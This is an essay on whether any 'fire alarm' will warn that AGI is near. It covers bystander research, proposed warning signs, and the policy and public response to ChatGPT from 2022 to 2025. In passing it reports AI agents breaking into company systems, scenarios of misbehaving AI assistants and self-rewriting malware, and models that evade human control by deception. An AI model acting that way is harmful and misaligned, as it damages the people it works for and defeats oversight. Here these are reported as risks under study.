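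Guylène Proulx, who studied evacuations at the National Research Council of Canada, wrote a bulletin called *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000). In *Evacuation* (2002), she and an engineer, Richardson, attributed the problem mainly to false alarms, which teach people in large buildings to ignore the signal whatever it sounds like. In addition, 94% of occupants did not know that the standard pattern of beeps means "evacuate". They took a live voice, over a loudspeaker or from a member of staff, more seriously than any bell.

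Fire alarms do get people to leave, but slowly. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (1994), Proulx filmed drills in four apartment buildings where residents had received a memo about a drill that week. Most of those who heard the alarm started to leave after about two and a half minutes, but times ranged from 30 seconds to over 24 minutes. In *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation* (2009), Nilsson and Johansson analysed unannounced evacuations of a cinema and found that people took more of their cues from others when the alarm was unclear or uninformative. This is the best evidence here for Yudkowsky's side, since it suggests that people would be less likely to falsely reassure one another if they all read a sign the same way.

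Grace's own guess was that alarms mostly help by telling people about a fire they haven't noticed, often because they are asleep. She listed several other ways they might work:

- The noise is unbearable, so even someone who is sure there is no fire wants to get away from it.
- An authority stands behind the alarm. A student who stays in a dormitory will have a row with the university police, so leaving shows obedience and reveals nothing about fear.
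- Leaving is the norm, and a cooperative person follows it.
- Someone who said beforehand "if the alarm goes, I'll go" can keep their word without seeming nervous.
- The alarm gives a cautious person something to point to. They no longer have to defend their own sense of smell.

She applied the last of these to AI. It is easier to ask "have you seen GPT-3?" (the language model OpenAI released in 2020) than to say that AI seems frightening. Such evidence can embolden a few people at a time, without everyone having to know that everyone else has seen it.

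Grace also objected to the common-knowledge account on logical grounds. If people know that alarms sometimes fail to make leaving respectable, nobody who hears one can be certain that it has worked this time. That uncertainty rules out strict common knowledge, but not the weaker condition of common p-belief. An alarm that works nine times in ten can still coordinate people who need to be only 75% sure of one another.

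### Is it fear that people hide?

The 2017 essay blamed inaction on the fear of looking foolish. Grace found this plausible from her own experience, then listed evidence that doesn't fit. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard someone have a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help when they believed four others were also listening, though none of them could see what they did. In the smoke experiment, people who stayed seated said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. Two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. The first person in a group to notice took a median of 20 seconds, while people on their own took under five.

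She also thought of many situations that produce the same paralysis without any danger. Most people would hesitate to leave a room full of others filling in forms if they saw hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. They hesitate to correct a professor's equation, or to be the first to dance. A friend gave her the word "groupstruck" for someone hampered by the presence of onlookers.

One of Grace's explanations is that walking out looks like asking the others to follow, and if nobody does, everyone learns how little standing the person has. To distinguish this from shame about fear, suppose someone says, "I'm going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." That should be painful to say if people mainly want to hide their fear, but it should make leaving easier if they mainly dread a failed bid to lead, because it asks nothing of anyone. Grace expected it to make leaving easier,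 though she offered only her intuition. On this view, a researcher who quietly moves to safety work risks much less embarrassment than one who calls on the whole field to stop.

The group may also be right and the lone person too jumpy. Three people who each find the smoke doubtful have more evidence than one, and societies do sometimes panic over nothing. Staged emergencies in a laboratory can't settle this, because nobody in them is really in danger.

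In a later analysis, *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants. They found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a modest effect. It was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, which the researchers attribute to people recognising dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the same analysis for a stronger claim, that the effect does not hold in violent emergencies and can even reverse. In their abstract, Fischer and colleagues claim only that the effect shrinks with danger in general and disappears in certain dangerous cases.

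Camera footage is even more encouraging. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, bystanders intervene in just over 90% of filmed public fights and assaults in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. The review also cites work in which the level of danger made no difference to whether bystanders intervened, which is hard to reconcile with the 2011 result.

The 90% figure counts incidents in which at least one person stepped in. If ten people are watching and each independently has a 21% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 90%. A crowd of hesitant people can therefore be very reliable when one helper is enough, but a pause in AI development needs nearly all the competitors to act at once. The research on dangerous emergencies offers hope only if people come to recognise AGI as an emergency as clearly as they recognise a street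 fight, which Yudkowsky said would not happen.

### Concern that grows without a signal

In Grace's account of how groups respond to danger, one person idly asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says, a little less idly, that it might be smoke. A third gets up to look. Each person is testing how much worry the group will accept, and the worry grows or fades depending on how the others respond. Grace once heard a tremendous bang while standing in a foreign square with colleagues. They joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and searched for news on her phone. The jokes might have led to a serious conversation, but people answered them only with more jokes.

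The first person to leave bears most of the embarrassment and makes leaving easier for the next. After a while the people outside form a group with its own pride, and a newcomer can join them without defying everybody. Worry may then become a sign of political allegiance, as it did with climate change, so that each half of the population is embarrassed to disagree with its own side.

Grace tested this against other risks and found plenty of action but little that looked like a siren.

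| Risk | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | A few scientists worried first. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. |
| Recombinant DNA | A handful of biologists raised concerns about some experiments. The field met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions, with some scientists opposed to the end. |
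| Climate change | Many events have been called alarms. None produced agreement, yet a great deal of action followed. |
| Covid | Concern rose and fell in waves, and people judged one another for too much caution and for too little. |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima comes closest to a single alarm, but it was unclear what "leaving the building" would mean. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. |

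These cases refute the idea that people do nothing until an alarm goes off. They don't show that AGI will have an alarm, and Grace did not claim that they do. They also don't show whether gradual concern builds fast enough. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals came in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report, when the ozone layer could still recover. The deadline for AGI is unknown, and Yudkowsky did not expect humanity to get a second chance.

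In a footnote, Grace wrote that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that the moment when everyone acts together would come too late. So she disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about what people should do. She objected to treating the building as on fire just because no alarm will ever ring, since the absence of an alarm is not evidence of a fire. She wanted people to ask whether they would be embarrassed to voice serious concern about AI to their current friends and, if so, to raise their estimate of the danger by as much as the embarrassment had probably lowered it.

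### Alarms that people could build

Yudkowsky looked for an alarm among the things that AI systems might do. Grace pointed out that fire alarms are made by people, who chose how much smoke should trigger the siren, wired it up, and taught children at school what it meant. By this reasoning, the physicist Stephen Hawking's announcement that AI worried him was more like an alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

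Many of her remedies remove that responsibility from the person who has to act. A dean who writes a dormitory's evacuation rule isn't in the room when the bell rings, so has no reason to feel silly. An AI company could likewise write its rules while things are calm and employ a "fire warden" with the authority to halt projects. In a filmed experiment, people who had sat through an alarm moved at once when someone in a safety vest told them to.

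Other remedies change how people discuss the risk. People find it easier to admit worry to one person than to a crowd, so an organiser can have an audience discuss a question in pairs before anyone speaks in public. A nervous person can also cite surveys. Grace mentioned her own, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. She also advised people to name a personal trigger in advance, so that they would notice if their standards began to slip, and to be curious about other people's fears even when they sound odd.

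Her most ambitious proposal was to build the alarm. People would pick measurable benchmarks before anyone had a motive to dispute them, get respected bodies to agree on what meeting each one would mean and what precautions should follow, and publish how far away each benchmark is. Companies later tried something similar with capability thresholds.

She added that such a measure "needn't be accurate at all", but evacuation research contradicts this, because false alarms are the main reason people stay at their desks when an alarm rings. If an AGI alarm rang in 2025 and five uneventful years followed, the next one would be easier to ignore. For buildings, Proulx and Richardson recommend maintaining the equipment and telling people afterwards why the alarm went off, and the second step would be easy to copy for AGI alarms.

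### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already proposed a set of warning signs in February 2020, comparing them to the canaries that miners used to detect gas. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarised his argument: AGI poses little risk for now, warning signs will come before it and leave ample time to prepare, and until then problems such as AI's effect on jobs deserve more attention.

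Etzioni's canaries were AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. In the full Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and Etzioni thought a machine passing it would come too late to serve as a warning. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed the list as a middle path between panic and dismissal. It described the conversational canary as a system that can answer complex queries and handle exploratory searches.

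One of these warning signs had already appeared. Language models had mastered the original Winograd schemas the year before, and researchers at his institute had built a harder set in response. Chatbots have since passed the looser version of the test as well.

By late 2026 the other three are partly met. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared for. Chatbots answer medical questions for millions of people and do well on written cases, but a human doctor is normally still responsible for the patient. Coding agents can design and run a machine learning experiment from a plain request, though people mostly decide the purpose of the research. Etzioni did not specify how much driving, medical work or problem-setting would count, so people can disagree about whether these warning signs have appeared.

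The main objection was that the canaries might not give enough warning. One reader broke Etzioni's argument into steps: human-level AI is very unlikely within a couple of decades; canaries will collapse before it arrives; after that there will be ample time to design off-switches and draw red lines; therefore the risk is negligible. The conclusion depends mainly on the third step, for which Etzioni gave little support. Miners relied on canaries because gas affects the birds sooner than it affects people, but nobody knows whether progress in AI will produce self-driving cars before AGI. Safety rules may also keep a capable car or an AI doctor off the market for years, in which case there would be no warning until after the danger had arrived.

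Etzioni also compared early preparation to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize is supposed to justify any stake. The comparison holds only if the chance is tiny. His canaries were meant to show when the chance was no longer tiny, so he could not use them to prove that it started out that way.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to replace one expert's choices with a method. A group of experts first names the milestones that might lead to some outcome. The group then draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each milestone to the others it would help to bring about. A good canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it. If better memory would help a machine to plan, converse and run long projects, while winning some video game would help with nothing else, memory is the better canary.

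The method partly answers Yudkowsky's point that engineers achieve the easiest feats first, through shortcuts that don't help with later ones. Experts who expect a feat to have a shortcut will draw few arrows from it. If engineers find a shortcut the experts didn't expect, the later milestones will fail to follow and everyone can see that the graph was mistaken. But the arrows come from people whose forecasts changed by decades with the wording of a question. The arrows also don't show timing, so a group could agree on the graph without knowing whether the last milestone will come two years or twenty after the canary.

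The two researchers called their method a prototype. *Artificial Canaries* illustrates it with AI applications that could undermine democracy and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence. The researchers wanted to give the public time to influence a technology before its effects became too large to govern. That doesn't require everyone to agree that AGI is near, because a regulator can act on a warning sign of political manipulation whatever its staff believe about AGI.

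### A list of scenarios with probabilities

In late 2021 a blogger imagined how an alarm might come about. The blogger defined an alarm as roughly anything that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian did at the time. Christian had written *The Alignment Problem*, a measured popular book about the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want.

This requires more agreement than a consensus alarm does, since nine in ten is well above "most", but the researchers need only sound worried, and they could be worried about something other than AGI being near. Because it depends on what they say aloud, though, each would soon hear that the others were worried too.

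The blogger admitted to having no basis for the probabilities worth defending. These are the main ones:

| Scenario | Probability given in 2021 |
|---|---|
| A clear consensus among recognised experts by the late 2020s | 15% |
| Venture capitalists put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% for a valid alarm, 15% for a false one |
| AI companies spend about $100 billion a year on computing | 20% for a valid alarm, 10% for a false one |
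| Military leaders decide that human-level AI is 5 to 10 years off | 8% |
| Self-rewriting malware does serious damage | 10% for an alarm, 60% for damage without one |
| AI assistants and employees misbehave conspicuously | 30% for an alarm, 30% for publicity without one |
| AI overtakes people in one field after another, at a pace nobody can measure | 15%, with confusion and no clear alarm |
| A machine passes a serious Turing test and people conclude that AI is safe | 5% |

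The scenarios overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added together. The blogger gave a further 15% to an alarm of some other kind and 25% to there being neither an alarm nor an interesting reason for its absence. If the listed alarms overlapped as much as possible, their combined probability would be 30%, the largest single figure, and the extra 15% would bring the chance of an alarm to 45%. Because of the 25%, that chance could be at most 75%. The blogger took Yudkowsky's argument seriously but still thought an alarm was about as likely as not, or likelier.

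Spending on AI is now well past the scale that the blogger had in mind. In 2024 a reader who went back over the list noted that the start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised $1 billion with practically no product. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion before it had a product on sale. Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, an average of about $180 billion each, though not all of it is for AI. There is no sign that nine in ten AI researchers now sound more worried than Christian did in 2021. People could accept that companies were spending this much and still think that the companies were right, that they were in a bubble, or that they were building something dangerous.

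The expert scenario has until the end of the decade to come true. The agent break-ins of 2026 are a fair test of the two scenarios about misbehaving software, in which the blogger expected any alarm from AI employees to come too late to be much of a warning. The 2024 reader thought the confusing scenario, in which machines overtake people field by field, described the present rather well. The same reader thought the link between warning signs and responses looked close to random.

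Yudkowsky had predicted that anyone who proposed a fire alarm would be contradicted by the next person to propose one, and on this evidence he was right. Etzioni's warning signs were technical feats, while the blogger's mostly involved money, experts and accidents. Etzioni thought a machine would pass the Turing test too late for it to serve as a warning, while the blogger imagined a machine passing it harmlessly and everyone relaxing.

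### The alarm that somebody tried to pull

In April 2022, after a week of striking research papers, an anonymous writer on a forum for people concerned about AI risk called on the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, funded much of the work on AI safety. The writer thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and wanted a campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing power.

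The replies were friendly but mostly unconvinced. The papers alarmed several readers too, but the post contained no plan, and one reader feared that the movement would use up its credibility and achieve nothing. Another expected a successful alarm to produce hasty rules and shift power from researchers to government agencies that the movement did not control. One reply noted that papers tend to cluster before conference deadlines. Another proposed a trade in which everyone would work on the projects of people with short timelines for three years and, if the world still existed, those people would work on everyone else's projects for the next fifteen.

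Within days the writer withdrew the call, describing it as rash and an expression of exasperation, but kept the estimate. The retreat shows a difficulty that Grace's essay passes over quickly, which is that an alarm coordinates people only if they already agree on who may raise it and what to do when they hear it. In this case the writer had to ask who was supposed to raise the alarm, and there was no answer.

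One reply fits Grace's picture of gradual concern better than any of the arguments do. A machine learning researcher described how their estimates of the time until AGI had shortened over fifteen years, without any single event settling the matter. They first expected AGI in 60 to 90 years, then in 40 to 60 after AlphaGo and 15 to 30 after the language model GPT-2. By 2022 they put most of the probability between 2 and 15 years.

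### Would a disaster help?

Some people who accepted that AI achievements wouldn't cause consensus alarm hoped that an accident would. In October 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, argued that such "warning shots" probably wouldn't change much. He noted that Covid had killed millions of people, yet governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Few people profit from that research or would miss it. If a disaster on that scale couldn't end it, he saw little hope that a smaller one would stop AI companies with fortunes at stake.

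The comparison is imperfect because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, and if the pandemic began in a market, it was no warning about laboratories. On that reading, Covid was another ambiguous sign, and it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to an accident that an AI system had plainly caused. Soares could reply that the possibility of a leak should have been warning enough, and that companies will also dispute the cause of an AI accident. His example is also dated, because an American executive order suspended federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

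Grace had used the same pandemic as an example of a lot of action without an alarm, and both descriptions are accurate. Governments closed schools and paid for vaccines within a year because people were dying of Covid, but did much less about the research that might cause the next pandemic. If governments respond to an AI accident the same way, they will act quickly against whatever caused the damage, but anyone who wants them to prepare for AGI will still have to persuade them that it is coming.

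## ChatGPT and the response of governments and the public, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. No disaster followed, but over the next thirteen months governments did more about AI than Soares had expected them to do even after one. The US Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the dangers of advanced AI, and EU negotiators agreed on rules for the models behind chatbots. One could reasonably conclude from this that ChatGPT was the fire alarm for AGI.

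Barnett (2023) gave the fullest version of this reply in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Governments had begun to act while AI was still fairly harmless and had almost no effect on the economy, whereas stories about AI catastrophe, he thought, usually assume that people notice the danger too late or do little about it. He expected governments to do more as the systems grew more powerful and more people feared losing control of them. He put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible tests for deceptive AI models before 2035 at 60 to 90%.

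He therefore advised people who worry about AI to spend less effort on raising the alarm and more on getting the rules right. In 1998 Congress had passed a bipartisan copyright law that, in his view, criminalised harmless acts and may have discouraged cryptography research. He worried more about hasty, badly designed AI laws than about having no AI laws.

If ChatGPT made it respectable for presidents and senators to discuss losing control of AI, then an event well short of AGI did much of what Yudkowsky said in 2017 no such event would do.

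### What officials said had prompted them

The link to ChatGPT is clearest in the Senate. On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a clone of his voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked the senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

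Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It does not mention ChatGPT. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, bad poetry written by a machine, and cloned voices. Reed added that the president had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about.

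In April 2023, British ministers announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models and named ChatGPT as an example of such a model. The government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis, which began with the public releases of late 2022 and early 2023.

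In the European Union, ChatGPT made an existing dispute over general-purpose AI urgent and probably made the resulting rules stronger. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021 with rules for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. These rules were a poor fit for a model with thousands of uses, and member states had been drafting provisions on general-purpose AI since that year. In February 2023 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, told Reuters that ChatGPT had shown both the opportunities and the risks of AI, and that this was why Europe needed solid rules. In December negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

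According to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*, China's government published rules on "deep synthesis", roughly what others call generative AI, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the regulation that followed the launch would therefore have come even without it.

### The policy window

A focusing event is political scientists' term for a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem up the agenda. In John Kingdon's account, the best known, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately, and a policy window opens when they briefly come together. An event can open the window, but which policy governments adopt depends on who has a proposal ready.

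Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, apply this framework to ChatGPT and argue that its launch helped large technology companies gain still more power. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, examined the first international responses, including those of the G7 and the Bletchley summit. The urgent questions Ulnicane lists are copyright, disinformation and discrimination, none of which depends on AGI being near.

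*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many of those laws covered specific matters such as police use of AI, profiling, or faked political advertisements.

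Some of Barnett's readers said he had given the chatbot credit that belonged to people. One wrote that the measures did not "just happen", because people worried about AI risk had put a huge amount of work into them. Another pointed to China, where such people had less influence but the government had still regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. This reader took that as evidence that governments wanted to regulate AI for other reasons, but thought that fear of extinction had shaped key parts of Biden's order.

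Both explanations can be right. Advocates had been making their case for years, so their work can't easily explain why so much happened in 2023. But it can explain why an administration that had been impressed by fake pictures of a dog wrote an order whose definition of a dangerous model includes models that evade human control by deception.

### How far opinion moved

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) gives the results for the first three years:

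| | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |

Concern rose by 14 points in eight months, which is a large increase, but it did not start rising as soon as ChatGPT was released. Pew Research Center (2023) dates the second survey to December 2022, when ChatGPT was already online and concern had barely moved. Concern rose over the following months, as the more capable GPT-4, open letters from experts and a great deal of news coverage appeared. It then levelled off, at 50% in 2025 and, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026), 52% in June 2026, the same as three years earlier.

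Pew's question concerns daily life, so it doesn't distinguish people who worry about spam from people who worry about extinction. YouGov asked about the end of the human race in April 2023 and found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned, but a single poll taken after ChatGPT's launch can't show whether concern changed. Monmouth University asked a similar question before and after the launch, and the share who were worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023, though ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused all of an increase over eight years.

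Politicians' views shifted as well. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in the United States in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences during that year. Also, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so their new opinions committed them to little.

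In Sweden, however, academics led the newspaper debate about AI while party politicians said relatively little, according to preliminary findings by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024). *Setting the AI Agenda* covers opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards.

Researchers' forecasts are better evidence on the claim about AGI than any of this. AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey, including the question of when machines will be able to do every task, an ability it calls high-level machine intelligence.

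| Answers from | Combined 50% date | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | about 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | about 17 |

The experts' forecast date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one. This is the best evidence that something in 2023 changed experts' minds about AGI itself, and it counts against Yudkowsky's forecast that the typical researcher would continue to see AGI as an enormous, distant challenge. GPT-4 also arrived between the second and third surveys, so nobody can say how much of the change is due to ChatGPT.

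Even so, 24 years is not "near" in the sense of the 2017 essay, where it meant ten years at most. In the 2023 survey, the date for automating every *occupation* was still 2116, although it had been 2164 the year before. Researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before, but their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%.

### Why November 2022?

OpenAI said at the launch that it had built ChatGPT from a model that finished training early in 2022. Developers had already been paying to use similar models for months, and some had had access to GPT-3 since 2020. OpenAI improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but the main change was that anyone could now type a question in plain English on a free web page.

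ChatGPT's launch made a fairly old ability visible. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the launch as a media event, a staged public occasion that made the technology's potential "tangible, discussable, and debatable". By the summer of 2023, as Courthouse News reported, teachers were coping with essays written by ChatGPT, lawyers were preparing briefs with language models, and Hollywood's writers were on strike partly because of AI.

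In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky predicted that any general panic would be "uncorrelated with real timelines except by total coincidence". The delay partly supports this. Public concern followed OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. If it had followed what AI could do, much of it should have come in 2020 or early 2022. If OpenAI had waited another year and nobody else had released a good chatbot, people would have stayed calm for another year, and AGI would have been no further away.

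But "total coincidence" is an overstatement. A chat page attached to the language models of 2017 would not have impressed the public, so the reaction could not have come much before the ability did. It came between several months and two and a half years after. This lag makes public concern a poor guide to timing, but it is still evidence that something has happened.

The lag also affects which dangers people prepare for. An attendee of the 2023 Bletchley summit reported almost no discussion of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Less than three years later, agents were breaking into companies' computers. The attendee guessed that the agents of 2023 were too mediocre for anyone to picture good ones, just as regulators could not picture what GPT-3 implied until they saw ChatGPT.

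Yudkowsky expected a Hollywood film to start the panic, but in Reed's account a film only added to worries that Biden already had. On the trivial dangers Yudkowsky expected, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 in the six months after.

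Ryazanov and colleagues then took 200 sentences from each period that contained words about danger and had two people classify them. The two readers judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from the first period, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from the second. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to specific abuses such as fraud, and secondly to vague threats that the article never explained, which roughly doubled as a share. A newspaper reader in 2023 would have learned much more about scam emails than about how soon AGI might arrive.

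### The same year, three lessons

In an online discussion after the release of GPT-4, one reader wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to have been wrong and that there had been a fire alarm. The reader said they would never have predicted in 2017 that AI risk would become so mainstream. Someone replied that concern might last about a year, and that if dangerous AGI then arrived two to four years later, people would dismiss the subject as a stale problem from 2023. The first reader thought concern was more likely to grow, since companies would keep releasing stronger systems, but admitted that worry about Covid had fallen much faster than the danger.

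Judging by Pew's figures, neither of them was quite right. Concern stayed level after 2023 while AI systems became far more capable, which is hardly better than if concern had faded.

MIRI (2024) said in a January 2024 strategy update that ChatGPT and other developments seemed to have "shifted the Overton window in a lot of groups", meaning the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. Yudkowsky had allowed for such shifts in 2017, when he expected more events like Elon Musk's tweets about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI. He described the tweets as heaving a rock through the Overton window.

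For most of its existence, the institute had focused on technical research because it saw little hope that governments would stop AI development. It now put policy and public communication first, partly because it had become less hopeful that researchers would find technical solutions in time. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If that proved impossible for now, it wanted governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. It also hoped that work done now would be useful if a major AI accident alarmed politicians further. Soares had expected less from such accidents fifteen months earlier.

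A MIRI staff member dissented in the same document. She thought research was the institute's real strength over the longer term, and that solid technical evidence would persuade regulators and laboratories better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

After looking at the same twelve months, Barnett recommended less public advocacy, while MIRI took it up. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to make powerful AI systems safe, and only secondarily about governments. If ordinary regulation can manage the risk, a year in which governments started regulating is very good news. One of Barnett's critics, who believed that little short of a complete halt would be enough, found the same year only slightly encouraging.

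### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another directing officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. One of Barnett's readers had given a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety researchers would be calling Biden's order largely unhelpful.

The AI summits shifted their focus away from safety. In May 2024, the Seoul meeting added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. By the Paris meeting in February 2025, the title no longer included the word "safety", and Vice-President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

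Leicht (2024) predicted much of this in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published seven weeks before the repeal. He argued that advocates had tried to pass more than the policy window allowed. Rules against future dangers impose costs immediately but don't visibly improve anyone's life. The attempts also created organised opponents, who helped defeat a Californian safety bill in 2024 and would mobilise faster next time.

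He also thought the warnings had damaged advocates' credibility. Some advocates had used the example of AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid to politicians. When later evidence suggested that models at the time gave limited help with such weapons, politicians had a reason to doubt the next warning.

Leicht suggested that advocates should have concentrated on founding expert bodies such as the safety institutes, and postponed the fight over binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. He acknowledged that this moderate version of the waiting strategy works only if AI becomes dangerous gradually, with accidents that people can learn from before the worst one.

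More of the government response survived than the American repeal suggests. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the British institute kept testing models under its new name. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, and in September California enacted a narrower safety law than the bill that had failed. Mostly laws and staff remained, while the declarations and the presidential order, which had taken less effort to produce, were also easier to abandon.

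### The episode on the five-part test

ChatGPT easily meets the condition that the sign be public. By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users within two months, and everyone who used it knew that others were using it too.

Most people did not think ChatGPT showed that AGI was near. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years to AGI, while the much larger AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, was probably the most alarmed head of government at the time. Yet in a speech a week before the summit, he said that losing control of AI was not something people needed to lose sleep over yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

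Governments therefore could not know that others read ChatGPT that way. But at Bletchley, the governments of the United States, China and 26 other countries signed, in front of one another, a statement that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. This established something weaker, close to common knowledge of a possible danger, but the declaration gives no date for that danger.

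**Voicing worry about AI became easier for a while.** This condition was partly met, in some places, for about a year and a half. At a Senate forum in late 2023, which MIRI's chief executive attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. That spring, an activist had written of crying with relief because people could finally say in public what they thought about extinction. Speaking out later became harder again. By late 2024, Leicht was warning that the label "decel", for someone who wants to slow technology down, would stick to safety advocates and hurt them.

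ChatGPT came early enough to be useful as a warning. Nearly four years have passed since its launch without general agreement that anyone has built an AGI. A researcher who took it as the signal and changed jobs in early 2023 has had more than three years to work, already longer than the warning assumed in the earlier example of six years' preparation.

ChatGPT thus fails as a consensus alarm on the second and third conditions, which are the ones that concern AGI, so Yudkowsky's central claim survives. His picture of people sitting quietly until the end is less accurate, because many people argued in 2023 about the signs of danger they saw.

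## Public statements by experts, 2015 to 2026

People who used ChatGPT could see that everyone else was using it, but not what everyone else thought of it. Open letters make their signatories' opinions public. A researcher who signs one knows that colleagues will see the name, and the colleagues know that the researcher expects this. Two people can watch the same Go match and draw opposite conclusions, whereas people who sign a letter have agreed to a conclusion written down in advance. Unlike a capability milestone by itself, a letter can therefore make an opinion common knowledge, but only the opinion stated in its text.

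### Why the order of signatures matters

People differ in how many others must do something risky before they will join in. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) called this number a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, and the person with threshold 1 joins. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

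If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator breaks a window and everyone else looks on, because they are all waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

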